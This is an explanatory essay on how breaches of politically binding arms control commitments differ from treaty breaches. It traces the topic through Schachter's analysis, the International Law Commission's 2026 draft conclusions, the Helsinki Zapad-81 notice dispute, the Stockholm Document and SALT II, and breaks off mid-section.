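# Breaches of politically binding arms control commitments, from SALT II to AI compute pledges

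## Legal obligations, political commitments and what a breach of each means

Arms control agreements are promises between states to limit, count or disclose their weapons and forces. Some are treaties in force, and a state that breaks one breaks international law. But governments have also put many such promises, including missile limits, notice of military exercises and troop inspections, in documents that they signed and meant to keep but that create no duty under international law. Diplomats call these promises "political commitments" or "politically binding". The standard example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which thirty-five states promised, among other things, to announce their large military maneuvers. The first agreements between governments on the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI) will probably take this form too. That gives new importance to the old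 question of whether a state can breach a promise that is not law, and what other states may do about it.

On January 23, 1984, President Ronald Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet noncompliance with arms control agreements. In the accompanying message and fact sheet (Reagan Library 1984), the administration found that the Soviet Union was violating two provisions of SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. The United States had signed the treaty but never ratified it, and in 1981 had made clear that it would not. The administration therefore divided the Soviet record at 1981, treating earlier conduct as a breach of a legal obligation and later conduct as a breach of a political commitment. Whether this distinction holds up depends on what legal effect a signature has before ratification, and on what force a commitment keeps once it is no longer legally binding.

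### Signature, ratification and the gap between them

Most lawyers start from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever name the states give it. Once negotiators have settled the text, a representative of each state usually signs it. Signature alone can bind a state if the negotiating states agreed that it should. States more often sign major arms control treaties subject to ratification, a later act by which a state consents to be bound. In the United States, the president may ratify only after two-thirds of the senators present have agreed. The states then exchange their instruments of ratification or deposit them with an agreed keeper, and the treaty enters into force as its terms provide. The central rule of treaty law, *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements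 must be kept"), applies only from that point. It requires the parties to perform the treaty in good faith.

Years can pass between the signing of a treaty and its entry into force. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The same duty applies to a state that has ratified the treaty and is waiting for it to enter into force, as long as the wait is not unduly long. This object-and-purpose obligation is legally binding but temporary. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, in 1974 and had still not ratified it ten years later. Because neither had said that it would not join, the Reagan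 administration regarded both as still bound by the obligation.

The interim duty forbids less than the treaty does. In *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution*, Curtis Bradley (2007) concluded from the drafting history of Article 18 that it forbids an action only if, once the treaty is ratified, the parties would find it much harder to carry out its terms or would lose much of what they stood to gain from it. His concern was partly constitutional, because if signing a treaty already obliged the United States to keep its core terms, a president could take on those duties without the Senate.

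On that reading, a state can depart from the text of a signed treaty without breaching its object-and-purpose obligation. Suppose a treaty caps missile launchers at 2,000, and a signatory builds 2,100 before ratification. Its conduct may be lawful, because it can still dismantle the extra 100 when the treaty enters into force. Hiding an unknown number of missiles before ratification is harder to excuse, because the other side could never verify the count afterwards.

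When the US administration wrote that both countries had been "obligated under international law" before 1981, it had to mean customary international law, the body of rules that states follow in general practice and accept as law. The Vienna Convention covers only treaties that states conclude after it has come into force for them. SALT II dates from June 1979, and the convention did not enter into force until January 1980. The Soviet Union joined it in 1986, and the United States has never ratified it. The fact sheet quotes the key phrase from Article 18 of the convention but does not mention the convention itself.

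### Telling a treaty from a political commitment

A treaty can have any name, so a document's title is weak evidence of whether it is legally binding. An agreement is binding only if the parties intend it to be. In *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Oscar Schachter (1977) explained how lawyers look for that intention and why they often struggle to find it. He observed that governments are reluctant to state in an agreement that it lacks legal force. During negotiations on the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, the Soviet Union, Switzerland and Romania objected to an explicit statement that it was not a treaty. The negotiators settled for a clause asking the Finnish government to send the text to the UN Secretary-General as a document "not eligible for registration" under Article 102 of the UN Charter, which requires UN members to register their treaties. Finland's covering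 letter stated more plainly that the Act was not a treaty, and Western delegations said aloud that they were making no legal commitment. Schachter found no sign that any other signatory disagreed.

When the parties have left no such clause, lawyers turn to the wording. Vague aims and declarations of principle suggest a political commitment, and exact undertakings suggest a treaty. But governments regularly conclude vaguely worded treaties on friendship or cultural cooperation, and nobody doubts that those treaties are binding. Exact undertakings can also be non-binding. In a "gentlemen's agreement" of 1908, Japan undertook to check the emigration of laborers to the United States, on the understanding that the United States would not pass discriminatory laws against Japanese immigrants. The two governments probably never thought it legally binding, yet they observed it for nearly two decades,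 until Congress passed such a law in 1924. Another gentlemen's agreement, made orally in London in 1946, set out precisely how groups of states would share the non-permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

The other main clue is whether the government later registered the document, published it among its treaties, or described it to parliament as an agreement with legal force. The Yalta agreement of 1945 shows that this clue can mislead. The State Department printed it in its series of executive agreements and listed it in *Treaties in Force*, but in 1956 told Japan that it was "simply a statement of common purposes" with no legal effect in transferring territory. A Soviet delegate maintained in 1969 that Yalta had created rights and obligations. Schachter suspected that the ambiguity was deliberate. None of these clues decides the matter alone, and he advised weighing them together.

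Domestic law can cover only legally binding agreements or extend to political commitments as well. The Case Act of 1972 required the US Secretary of State to send Congress every international agreement other than a treaty within sixty days of its entry into force, and the State Department read "agreement" to exclude documents with only political or moral weight. Schachter saw no constitutional reason why Congress could not ask for those documents too. In December 2022, Congress amended the act to cover significant nonbinding instruments.

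### The International Law Commission's text of 2026

The International Law Commission, a body of jurists whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify and develop international law, took up nonbinding international agreements in 2023. Governments welcomed the work cautiously. About fifty delegations spoke on it in the General Assembly's legal committee in 2024. Mathias Forteau, the French jurist who drafts the Commission's proposals as special rapporteur, recorded wide agreement that the outcome should not be prescriptive and should leave states the flexibility that makes such agreements useful (*Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, Forteau 2025). Israel wanted the Commission to produce only a final report. Oyarzabal (2024), a member of the Commission, warned against building a legal regime for nonbinding agreements that would mirror the law of treaties.

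In May 2026, the drafting committee defined a non-legally binding international agreement as a written agreement between states, between international organizations, or between the two, which "as such, does not create any rights or obligations" and has no other binding legal effect under international law. The committee's chair, Fife (2026), explained in *Non-legally binding international agreements* that the words "as such" strike a balance, because the participants do not intend to bind themselves but their agreement may still have legal relevance in other ways. For example, a court might use it as evidence of how the participants understand a treaty that does bind them. Signing a nonbinding agreement also does not release anyone from the rest of international law. The committee avoided treaty terms, using "participants" instead of "parties" and "adoption" instead of "conclusion".

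Members disagreed about how much weight to give an express statement that an agreement is not legally binding. Forteau had proposed that such a statement be "sufficient" to establish the participants' intention, but the committee changed this to "normally sufficient". Some members wanted the statement to create a presumption. Others objected that negotiators could then disclaim legal force while writing the rest of the text like a treaty, perhaps with a clause sending disputes to a tribunal. Fife also mentioned *Somalia v. Kenya*, in which the International Court of Justice held in 2017 that a "memorandum of understanding" was a binding treaty despite its title.

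The full International Law Commission provisionally adopted the five draft conclusions on June 5, the day the committee presented them, and adopted the chapter of its annual report on the topic on July 27, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026). Its summary of the year, *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (2026), confirms that explanatory commentaries accompanied the conclusions. Governments began debating the Commission's reports in the UN Sixth Committee on October 26.

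The Commission postponed work on the indicators for deciding whether an agreement is binding when its text contains no express answer, and on the legal implications of nonbinding agreements, which would include the consequences of a breach. The Sixth Committee therefore had a definition of a nonbinding agreement but no rule yet on what follows from breaking one. In *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, Anastasiia Santalova, who assisted the Russian member, reports that some Commission members found the phrase "legal implications of non-legally binding agreements" paradoxical, while others answered that such agreements do not exist in a legal vacuum. The special rapporteur is due to propose conclusions on both matters in 2027.

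### Schachter's account of breach

The most recent worked-out answer is Schachter's, from 1977. He expected nearly everyone to accept that a nonbinding agreement does not engage a state's legal responsibility, so a state that fails to keep it faces no claim for reparation and no judicial remedy. But he argued that a government can regard an undertaking as controlling its conduct while rejecting any legal sanction for departing from it. The lack of legal responsibility therefore does not mean, as people often conclude, that the parties need not keep the agreement or may act as though it did not exist. Henry Kissinger had said much the same to the Senate in 1975 about American undertakings in the Sinai disengagement. Some of them were not binding, but the United States was not "morally or politically free to act as if they did not exist."

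Schachter insisted that the absence of legal responsibility for breaking a nonbinding agreement is an empirical finding and does not simply follow from the definition of such an agreement. States had made a fair number of nonbinding agreements, and he saw no indication that anyone had treated nonperformance as a ground for reparation or legal sanctions. He therefore rejected an alternative rule that would treat a nonbinding agreement like a contract that either side may end at will, under which a state that broke the terms before giving notice would owe compensation.

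This is weak evidence, because it rests on an absence of claims and he did not survey cases in which a state might have made one. The absence is especially hard to interpret in arms control, where governments may not claim reparation for treaty breaches either. In its 1984 findings, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of violating both the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force, and the Helsinki Final Act, which it called a political commitment. It demanded the same things for both: explanations, clarifications and corrective actions. If a government does not claim reparation when a treaty is breached, we can learn little about a pledge from the government's failure to claim any when the pledge is broken.

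The definition also settles more than Schachter allowed. Under the general law of state responsibility, which the Commission codified in 2001, a state owes reparation for an internationally wrongful act, and an act is wrongful only if it breaches an international obligation. Given the Commission's 2026 wording, it follows almost as a matter of logic that breaking an agreement that creates no obligation does not by itself require reparation.

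It remains an empirical question whether governments that call an agreement nonbinding mean to exclude compensation or only a duty to stay in. The contract terminable at will would be a legal agreement with a very easy exit. States could make such agreements, but Schachter's limited evidence suggests that they do not have this in mind when they sign a political commitment. His claim is best read as one about what states intend. On that reading it is probably right, though a future group of states could intend something else and write it down.

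He also held that international law does not "govern" nonbinding agreements, which is why the Vienna Convention does not apply to them. This point was less settled than the first. At the conference that adopted the convention, Switzerland proposed expressly excluding political declarations and gentlemen's agreements. The Swiss legal adviser believed that international law did govern them and that the convention's definition of a treaty would otherwise cover them. The conference did not adopt the amendment, presumably because most delegates thought the definition already excluded such agreements. Schachter saw no harm in borrowing treaty rules where convenient, for instance to interpret an ambiguous term, as long as this did not turn the agreement into something its makers did not intend.

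Estoppel is one route by which a political commitment can still acquire legal consequences. It is a rule that stops a state from going back on a position when others have relied on it. Schachter gives the example of a government that informally agrees to a distribution of seats in an international body, then challenges the election as invalid after the members have voted accordingly. The body deciding the challenge might reasonably hold that the government is barred from making it.

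In this example, estoppel only protects a state that complied with the agreement against a legal challenge by a partner. It does not force the partner to perform. In arms control, it might stop a government from calling an inspection unlawful after it had agreed to such inspections and others had relied on that agreement. It would not give anyone a legal claim over missiles built above a politically agreed limit. Even this limited role for estoppel is contested. Santalova reported that in 2026 Commission members were more cautious about estoppel, and about any role for good faith, than about using nonbinding agreements to interpret treaties.

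Schachter complained that lawyers rarely got beyond saying what a political commitment is not, and he offered two elements of what it is. The first is that it works internally, as an instruction to the state's own officials to vote, legislate or give notice as the agreement requires. Outsiders can look for evidence of this. If a government signs a pledge to announce its military exercises but then issues no orders to its general staff, it has already begun to fail to keep the pledge.

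The second element is external. Each party gains a right to make representations to the others about how they are carrying out the agreement. A government that has signed can no longer dismiss a question about its exercises or missile tests as interference in matters that are exclusively its own. This partly settles who may allege a breach of a political commitment, since any participant may do so without showing that a legal duty existed. But the argument does not give any participant's judgment authority over another's. The accused state can make representations of its own, and usually does.

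Finally, non-observance can end the agreement. The parties may terminate it expressly, or they may depart from its terms in a manner, or on a scale, that confirms that they have rejected it. Schachter added that not every violation has this effect, since the other parties may still expect the state to comply in future. He gave no threshold, and one would be hard to set. The same conduct that proves a breach can therefore, if there is enough of it, prove that the commitment has ended. A treaty usually has a formal procedure for withdrawal or termination that distinguishes the two, but the participants in a pledge have to argue from behavior about which has happened.

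### What the other side may do

The law of state responsibility distinguishes two kinds of lawful response to a broken promise. *Retorsion* is an unfriendly act that breaches no obligation, such as expelling diplomats, stopping voluntary aid or ending restraint that the law never required. A state may resort to it at any time and for any reason. A *countermeasure* is an otherwise illegal act that the law excuses because it responds to another state's breach of international law. Under the Commission's 2001 articles, a countermeasure must aim to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance, be proportionate to the injury and involve no threat or use of force. The injured state must first call on the other to comply and, except in urgent cases, give notice and offer to negotiate.

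| Response | Breach of a legal obligation | Breach of a political commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Protest, demand for explanation | Permitted | Permitted; the commitment itself entitles each participant to complain |
| Retorsion | Permitted | Permitted |
| Suspending or ending the agreement | For a treaty in force, only on legal grounds, such as a material breach by the other side | Permitted at any time as far as law goes; the cost is political |
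| Countermeasures | Permitted within the limits above | Not permitted |
| Reparation | Owed | Not owed |
| Adjudication | Possible if both states have accepted a court's jurisdiction | No judicial remedy for the breach, though a court may have to decide whether the agreement is binding |

The row that matters most in practice is the one on countermeasures. Take the position in 1984, on the administration's own account of it. If the Soviet Union had broken only its political commitment to SALT II, the United States could lawfully have exceeded the SALT II limits in reply, because it too was keeping to them by choice. It could not have cited that breach as a reason to violate the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which was in force between the two countries. A breach of a legal obligation might have justified a proportionate step of that kind. (The administration also believed that the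 Soviet Union had "almost certainly" violated the 1972 treaty itself, which would have supplied separate legal grounds for a response.)

The usual lawful penalty for breaking a political commitment is losing whatever the other participants were giving voluntarily, which can be severe if they were giving a lot. A state that wants the promise kept but has nothing to withdraw can only protest. Suspending a treaty in response to a breach takes more justification. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention requires a material breach, which it defines as repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. A government that wants to leave a political commitment faces no such test, and may use a minor breach by its partner as an excuse.

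### Pledges, contracts and "soft law"

Many writers describe political commitments as "soft law", something between a treaty and an ordinary statement of policy. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal systematized this idea in 2000. Their paper *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* treats law as harder or softer by degrees, and grades agreements by how strongly they oblige, how precise they are and how far they delegate interpretation to a third party such as a court.

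Kal Raustiala, an American scholar of international law, rejected the category of "soft law" in *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005). Raustiala argued that an agreement is either a *contract*, which is legally binding, or a *pledge*, which is not. Governments treat the choice as binary and negotiate hard over it. Calling pledges "soft law" confuses legal form with how much an agreement demands of its parties and how it provides for monitoring and enforcement. A pledge can demand much more than a contract does, and either can include or omit inspections.

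Some documents combine binding and nonbinding provisions. Santalova described two codes of conduct against piracy, the Yaoundé Code and the Jeddah Amendment to the Djibouti Code. Their drafters declared them nonbinding except for a single provision in each, on mutual assistance in one and on consultations in the other. Forteau had argued that one binding provision makes the whole document a treaty. After members raised these examples, he promised to address such exceptional cases in the commentary. These cases are less of a problem for Raustiala than they first appear, since each clause can still be classified as binding or nonbinding.

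Schachter's "twilight" account and the binary view agree that a broken pledge creates no legal responsibility, though their titles suggest more disagreement. Estoppel, the one legal effect that might help a disappointed participant, is an ordinary rule of law that applies when one party relies on another's promise, and it does not require the promise itself to be partly law. The words "as such" in the Commission's definition fit this reading well. Raustiala's scheme leaves out the right to complain, which a pledge creates and a statement of policy does not. That right is most of what a political commitment gives the other participants.

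The binary view, that a commitment is either legally binding or not, is more useful for judging a breach because the accuser must state which kind of promise the other side broke and when. SALT II's written limits did not change in 1981, and neither did the satellites and radars each side used to monitor the other. Yet on the Reagan administration's account, an identical Soviet missile test could have breached international law in 1980 and a political pledge in 1982.

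## 1975 to 1986: Helsinki exercise notices, the Zapad-81 finding and the Stockholm Document

Unlike SALT II, which began as a signed treaty, the Helsinki Final Act was never a treaty, so the Reagan administration had no earlier legal obligation to cite when it accused the Soviet Union of violating the Act in the same January 1984 report. The accusation concerned the notice for one military exercise, Zapad-81, which Soviet forces held in September 1981. The case is small but unusually easy to examine, because the Final Act lists what a notice must contain and all the other signatories received the Soviet one.

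### Keeping the Final Act outside treaty law

The United States pressed hardest for a disclaimer of legal force, with some support from Britain and West Germany. Shortly before the signing on August 1, 1975, *Memorandum From Denis Clift of the National Security Council Staff* listed for President Gerald Ford three things that would together keep the Act from being legally binding: the non-registration clause, Finland's covering letter and the Act's closing sentence. In that sentence, the signatories cite the Act's political importance and declare "their determination to act in accordance with the provisions". Clift counted it as an indirect disclaimer because it mentions politics but not law. It is also good evidence that the signatories intended to carry out the provisions.

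The chapter on military confidence-building worried the Americans more than the other chapters did. It states that the participants "have adopted the following" and then lists what they "will" do, which left it unclear how firmly they were committed. The US delegation therefore put on record that it did not regard this chapter as legally binding, and no delegation objected (Russell, *The Helsinki Declaration*, 1976). Several other governments made similar statements about the Act as a whole. Schweisfurth found these statements too clear to need interpretation in his German study of the Act's legal nature, *Zur Frage der Rechtsnatur, Verbindlichkeit und völkerrechtlichen Relevanz der KSZE-Schlußakte* (1976).

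The negotiators also distinguished legal obligations from political commitments in the text. The *Final Act* (1975) of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) commits the participants to "fulfil in good faith" their obligations under international law. The wording for the Act's own provisions is weaker, saying that participants will "pay due regard to and implement" them, though "implement" is still a definite verb. The participants had ruled out a court, but they agreed to hold follow-up meetings, beginning in Belgrade in 1977, for a "thorough exchange of views" in which they could criticize one another's implementation.

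Ford described the bargain in much the same way to a group of Americans of Eastern European background a week before the signing. In his *Text of Remarks at a Meeting With Representatives of Americans* (1975), he called the document "neither a treaty nor is it legally binding" and said it involved "political and moral commitments". He said it would give the world a yardstick for measuring how well the Eastern governments lived up to their stated intentions. On October 1, 1975, NATO's Council agreed that the alliance's Political Committee could report on how the Act was working, and by November 1981 the committee had produced thirteen reports.

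### What states had to announce

The core military promise covers "major military manoeuvres" of more than 25,000 troops in Europe. A state must tell all the other participants through diplomatic channels at least 21 days before the start, or "at the earliest possible opportunity" if it arranges the maneuver at shorter notice. The notice must give:

- the maneuver's designation, if it has one
- its general purpose and the states involved
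- the type or types of forces engaged, and their numerical strength
- the area and the estimated time-frame

A state should add further details, such as the components of the forces, "if possible". For countries that extend beyond Europe, chiefly the Soviet Union, the duty to give notice applies only within 250 kilometers of a frontier that faces or is shared with another European participant, so most Soviet territory was exempt.

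Almost everything else is optional. States "may" announce smaller maneuvers, and "may, at their own discretion" announce major troop movements. They "will invite" one another to send observers, but "voluntarily and on a bilateral basis", and the host decides how many may come and under what conditions.

In the preamble, the participants accept a responsibility to implement prior notification "in accordance with the accepted criteria and modalities". The preamble also states that this notification, "deriving from political decision rests upon a voluntary basis". A government accused of sending a defective notice might cite this line to argue that the notices were optional too. The two lines are consistent if "voluntary" means that the states made the promise without legal compulsion, and the criteria define what they promised. Otherwise, the list of required contents would have no purpose.

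Early Soviet practice supports that reading. The Soviet government had accepted the measures grudgingly but at first treated them quite positively, according to a 1977 State Department intelligence paper published by Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog. Leonid Brezhnev praised the military side of the accord at Helsinki, and the news agency TASS gave the measures nearly a full page of its four-and-a-half-page account of the Act. On January 4, 1976, Moscow announced that a maneuver of "about 25,000 men" would begin in the Caucasus on January 25. This gave exactly 21 days' notice of an exercise barely at the threshold. Russell records that Moscow invited observers from Romania, Bulgaria, Yugoslavia, Greece and Turkey, and that all five countries accepted.

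By 1980 the notices had become less detailed. The Soviet Union announced an exercise of about 30,000 troops in East Germany that July, and East Germany announced a Warsaw Pact exercise of about 40,000 for September. NATO (1980) judged the content of both notices "poor". Both gave troop numbers but described the area and the participating units only vaguely. The East German notice did not give exact dates, and neither country invited observers.

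### The Zapad-81 notice

On August 14, 1981, the Soviet Union told the other signatories that it would hold maneuvers in the Baltic Sea and in its Byelorussian and Baltic military districts. The exercise, Zapad-81, ran from September 4 to September 12, so the Soviet Union had given exactly the 21 days' notice that the Helsinki Final Act required. But the notice omitted the number of troops and the types of units, according to NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1981). Western diplomats asked the Soviet foreign and defense ministries for these details, and NATO called their enquiries "fruitless".

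The later American account differs slightly. In *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Reagan (1987) told Congress that the notice had lacked the exercise's designation and the number of troops. Only the missing troop count appears in both accounts, and it is enough to support the charge. The Act requires the "numerical strength of the forces engaged" without the qualifier "if possible", and the Soviet Union had supplied the figure in 1976 and 1980. The other omissions are weaker grounds because a designation is required only if the maneuver has one, and "types of units" could mean either the types of forces, which are mandatory, or their components, which are not.

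The missing troop number also mattered because the Act's participants had adopted advance notice to reduce the danger of misunderstanding where states "lack clear and timely information" about military activities. The number of soldiers is among the first things a neighbor would want to know when trying to tell an exercise from preparations for an invasion. Both military districts named in the notice bordered Poland, where the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging Communist rule in the summer of 1981. NATO believed that Moscow was implicitly threatening force to influence events there.

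NATO's report of November 1981 nevertheless described "a controversy" over whether the Soviet notice was complete, and did not call it a violation. The United States took more than two years to reach its verdict. Reagan set up an interagency committee on verification in about January 1983, under his national security adviser, and Congress then required a report on Soviet compliance with arms control agreements "to which the Soviet Union is a Party". Countries are normally called parties only to treaties, and the Final Act is not a treaty, but the administration included it anyway. The Reagan Library fact sheet opens its entries for the other agreements with "Treaty Status", but it opens the Helsinki entry with "Legal Status" and identifies the Act as a political commitment.

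According to the public finding, the signatories had committed themselves to give notice "and other details" of maneuvers above the threshold, the Soviet notice was inadequate, and the Soviet Union had therefore "violated its political commitment". The finding refers to a duty of "appropriate" notification, a word that the Act does not apply to notices of maneuvers. It also does not specify what was missing from the Soviet notice, so a reader in 1984 could not have checked the charge from the fact sheet alone. The 1987 report named the two omissions.

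The administration stated the finding without a "probably", though it hedged several others in the same report. It could be definite because it was judging a diplomatic message that its own officials had received, so nobody had to interpret satellite images or radio signals. The only real dispute could be over what the Act required, and there is little to dispute in its text on troop numbers.

As far as the Western records show, the Soviet Union mostly stayed silent. The ministries in Moscow did not supply the figures in 1981. In 1984 the administration reported that it had discussed every activity in its report with Soviet officials, and that they had not been willing to meet its basic concerns. Neither NATO nor the administration recorded a Soviet argument that the notice was complete or that the number was not due. It would be wrong to treat this silence as an admission, since the accusers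 wrote all of these records. But on Schachter's 1977 account, participants in a political commitment are entitled to an explanation from one another, and refusing to give one is a separate failure.

The finding had very little effect. The administration demanded explanations and corrective action, but the exercise was over and its notice could no longer be corrected. Reagan also told Congress that the United States was still carrying out its own commitments, which suggests that it did not retaliate by sending notices with equally little detail. Three years later *National Security Decision Directive 260*, a secret order that the State Department has since published, set out general responses to Soviet noncompliance, including changes to American strategic and chemical weapons programs, but none specific to exercise notices. The Helsinki finding served mainly as one more item in a published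 record of Soviet conduct, which officials were to use under the directive to build public and congressional support.

### "In letter, but rarely in spirit"

Soviet notices improved after 1981. NATO (1982) recorded that the Warsaw Pact gave 21 days' notice of Shield 82, a large maneuver in Bulgaria. On June 6, 1984, the Soviet Union gave 22 days' notice of an exercise in the southern Baltic, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, this time stating the number of troops, 60,000. It invited no observers, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1984), the record of the British Parliament.

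In his 1987 report, Reagan stated that since Zapad-81 the Soviet Union had observed the Final Act "in letter, but rarely in spirit". It had announced every exercise that reached the threshold but no smaller ones, had provided "only the bare minimum of information", and had invited observers to half of the exercises it announced.

The fifty percent figure for observers seems to conflict with a statement by John Stanley, a British defense minister, who told the House of Commons in July 1984 that the Warsaw Pact had last invited NATO observers to a major maneuver in 1979. Both can be true if the Soviet Union invited only neutral or allied countries for most of the period, or started inviting NATO members again after Stanley spoke. The figure doesn't show which countries were invited, which matters because an invitation to Bulgaria would have done little to reassure West Germany.

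The unannounced smaller exercises were clearly not breaches, because a state "may" give notice of them but does not have to. The 1987 report is therefore misleading when it says that the Soviet Union "failed" to make voluntary notifications. Nor was it a breach to give only the minimum information, since the text requires no more. The administration seems to have accepted this, as it used the word "violated" only for 1981 and presented the rest as criticism.

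Whether a state broke its commitment by not inviting observers is harder to decide, because the participants wrote that they "will invite" them. They also promised, when conducting military activities in the area, to "duly take into account and respect" the aim of building confidence. A state that never invited anyone would have trouble showing that it had taken that aim into account. But the word "voluntarily" must leave states some choice, and a state that invited observers to half of its announced exercises had at least partly followed the clause. Stanley read the clause the same way, saying in Hansard (1984) that states were "encouraged" to invite observers but that there was "no absolute requirement to do so".

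In March 1986 another minister in his government, Tim Renton, did report "widespread breaches" of the Act's human rights provisions and complain of the Warsaw Pact's "selective interpretation" of its commitments (Hansard, 1986). So Britain too was willing to say that a state had breached a document without legal force, but it reserved the accusation for provisions that it thought imposed a requirement.

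American officials, like Soviet ones, sometimes read the Act restrictively. Soon after Helsinki, they looked for a way to avoid announcing Reforger, the regular exercise in which the United States sent reinforcements to Europe. Unredacted (2014) describes State Department cables in which advisers proposed calling it a "military movement" instead of a maneuver. The Act let each state decide whether to announce movements. If the Soviet Union breached the Act by doing only what the text required, an American attempt to do less by relabeling an exercise is hard to defend.

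Keeping the two categories apart also has a practical purpose. Governments agree to optional measures because they can decline to carry them out. If others count each omission as a violation, the next negotiation will produce fewer optional measures, and probably none. When a government does only what is required, the better response is to negotiate stricter requirements.

### What the Stockholm Document changed

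The thirty-five states opened a conference on confidence-building and disarmament in Stockholm on January 17, 1984, six days before Reagan sent Congress the Zapad-81 finding. Their mandate, agreed in Madrid the previous year, called for militarily significant, verifiable and politically binding measures covering the whole of Europe. The talks made little progress until the late summer of 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated that it would accept inspections on its own territory. The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) is dated September 19, though the delegates reached agreement three days later.

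| | Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated basis | "voluntary" | "politically binding" |
| Threshold for notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from certain European frontiers | All of the European part |
| Observers | Invited voluntarily | Invitations mandatory from 17,000 troops |
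| Calendar of coming exercises | None | Exchanged every year |
| On-site inspection | None | Up to three a year in any one country |

The new thresholds applied to forces organized as a division, or as at least two brigades or regiments. Several of the changes addressed complaints from the Helsinki years. States now had to announce many exercises that they could previously have held without notice, and inviting observers, once optional, became mandatory. States also had to give notice of large troop transfers into or within Europe, so calling Reforger a movement would no longer have avoided the requirement.

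The Stockholm Document required much longer notice for the biggest exercises. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* (1986), a state had to announce any maneuver of more than 40,000 troops at least a year ahead, and one of 75,000 at least two years ahead. Without that notice, it could not hold the exercise. Holding an exercise could therefore be a breach in itself, whereas under the Final Act a state could hold any exercise and breach its commitment only in what it told the others. The exception was alerts called without warning to the troops involved, which a state had to announce only when they began.

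Inspection was the larger innovation. A state that doubted another's compliance could ask to inspect the relevant area, and the other state had to agree within 24 hours and admit inspectors within 36 hours of the request. The receiving state could refuse a fourth inspection in the same year, or a second by the same country, and could keep inspectors away from sensitive sites, but it had no general right to refuse. The inspecting state had to send its report to all the participants. *Accord at Stockholm*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, concluded that no state could now mass forces without "prompt accountability and mandatory onsite inspection".

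In 1981 Western governments could ask for the number of troops in Zapad-81 and complain when they did not receive it. Under the Stockholm rules they could have sent officers to inspect the exercise. Refusing to admit them would have been a separate breach, visible to every participating state and much harder to excuse than an incomplete notice. Inspection still might not have settled the argument, because the inspectors could only report what they saw. The conference created no body to rule on whether a state had kept its promises, so each government would have reached its own verdict.

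Because the Stockholm Document was "politically binding", states could no longer argue, as they could under the Final Act, that the notices were voluntary. A breach still had no legal consequences. Governments later used the same phrase for the Final Act itself, as the Centre for European Reform's *The Helsinki Final Act at 50* (2025) notes, and for the Vienna Documents that succeeded Stockholm from 1990. The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors on its soil for decades, and it first agreed to admit them to its military exercises in a document it could have abandoned without breaking the law.

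The measures took effect on January 1, 1987, and Reagan told Congress that March that his administration would be "carefully assessing" Soviet compliance. The first test came in late August, when American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, in the Byelorussian military district, where the Soviet army had held part of Zapad-81.

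## 1977 to 1984: how SALT II came to be observed without ratification

The United States and the Soviet Union arrived at a political commitment on long-range nuclear weapons by default, whereas the states that met at Stockholm chose one from the start. The binding SALT I Interim Agreement expired in 1977, and the US Senate never voted on SALT II, the treaty meant to replace it. In both cases, each government separately announced that it would keep to the terms as long as the other did.

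### The Interim Agreement after its expiry

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an Interim Agreement on offensive weapons on the same day in May 1972. The Interim Agreement largely froze the number of launchers for strategic ballistic missiles (text in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of*, 2021). Neither side could start building more fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The United States had 1,054 of these and the Soviet Union an estimated 1,618, counting those under construction. Each could add submarine launchers, up to a ceiling, only by scrapping older launchers. The agreement also barred each side from deliberate concealment that would impede the other's "national technical means" of verification, such as satellites and radars.

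The Interim Agreement had a term of five years, to October 3, 1977. *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, a top-secret American paper in the Ford Library, set the goal of reaching a further agreement before that date, but the two governments did not reach one in time. On September 23, 1977, the US government declared that it would keep to the Interim Agreement while the SALT II talks continued, provided that the Soviet Union did the same. Moscow issued a matching statement, and the two governments signed nothing.

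American law probably explains why the United States issued a statement of intention in 1977 instead of formally extending the Interim Agreement. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 forbade the executive to "obligate" the country to limit its arms in a militarily significant way without a treaty or new legislation. Congress had approved the Interim Agreement by joint resolution in 1972, and a formal extension would presumably have needed another. A statement of intention created no obligation, so it needed no vote. *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control*, by the former US arms control lawyers Bunn and Rhinelander (1997), makes this argument about the reciprocal nuclear withdrawals that Washington and Moscow announced in 1991, and the argument fits 1977 equally well. The paper also counts the lack of obligation as a disadvantage, because either side can change its mind more easily.

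When the limits on offensive missiles expired in October 1977, the ban on concealing those missiles expired with them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty contained a similar ban, but it protected only the monitoring of that treaty. Each side's ability to count the other's offensive missiles therefore depended partly on the other's willingness not to hide them.

A month later, on November 3, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance briefed senators in closed session on the treaty he hoped to conclude. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), he told them the treaty would require the Soviet Union to dismantle about 300 strategic delivery vehicles (missile launchers and heavy bombers). The Interim Agreement had required no such cut.

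### SALT II without a Senate vote

President Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on June 18, 1979. The treaty set a ceiling of 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles for each side, falling to 2,250 in 1981, and was to last until the end of 1985. Carter sent it to the Senate four days after the signing.

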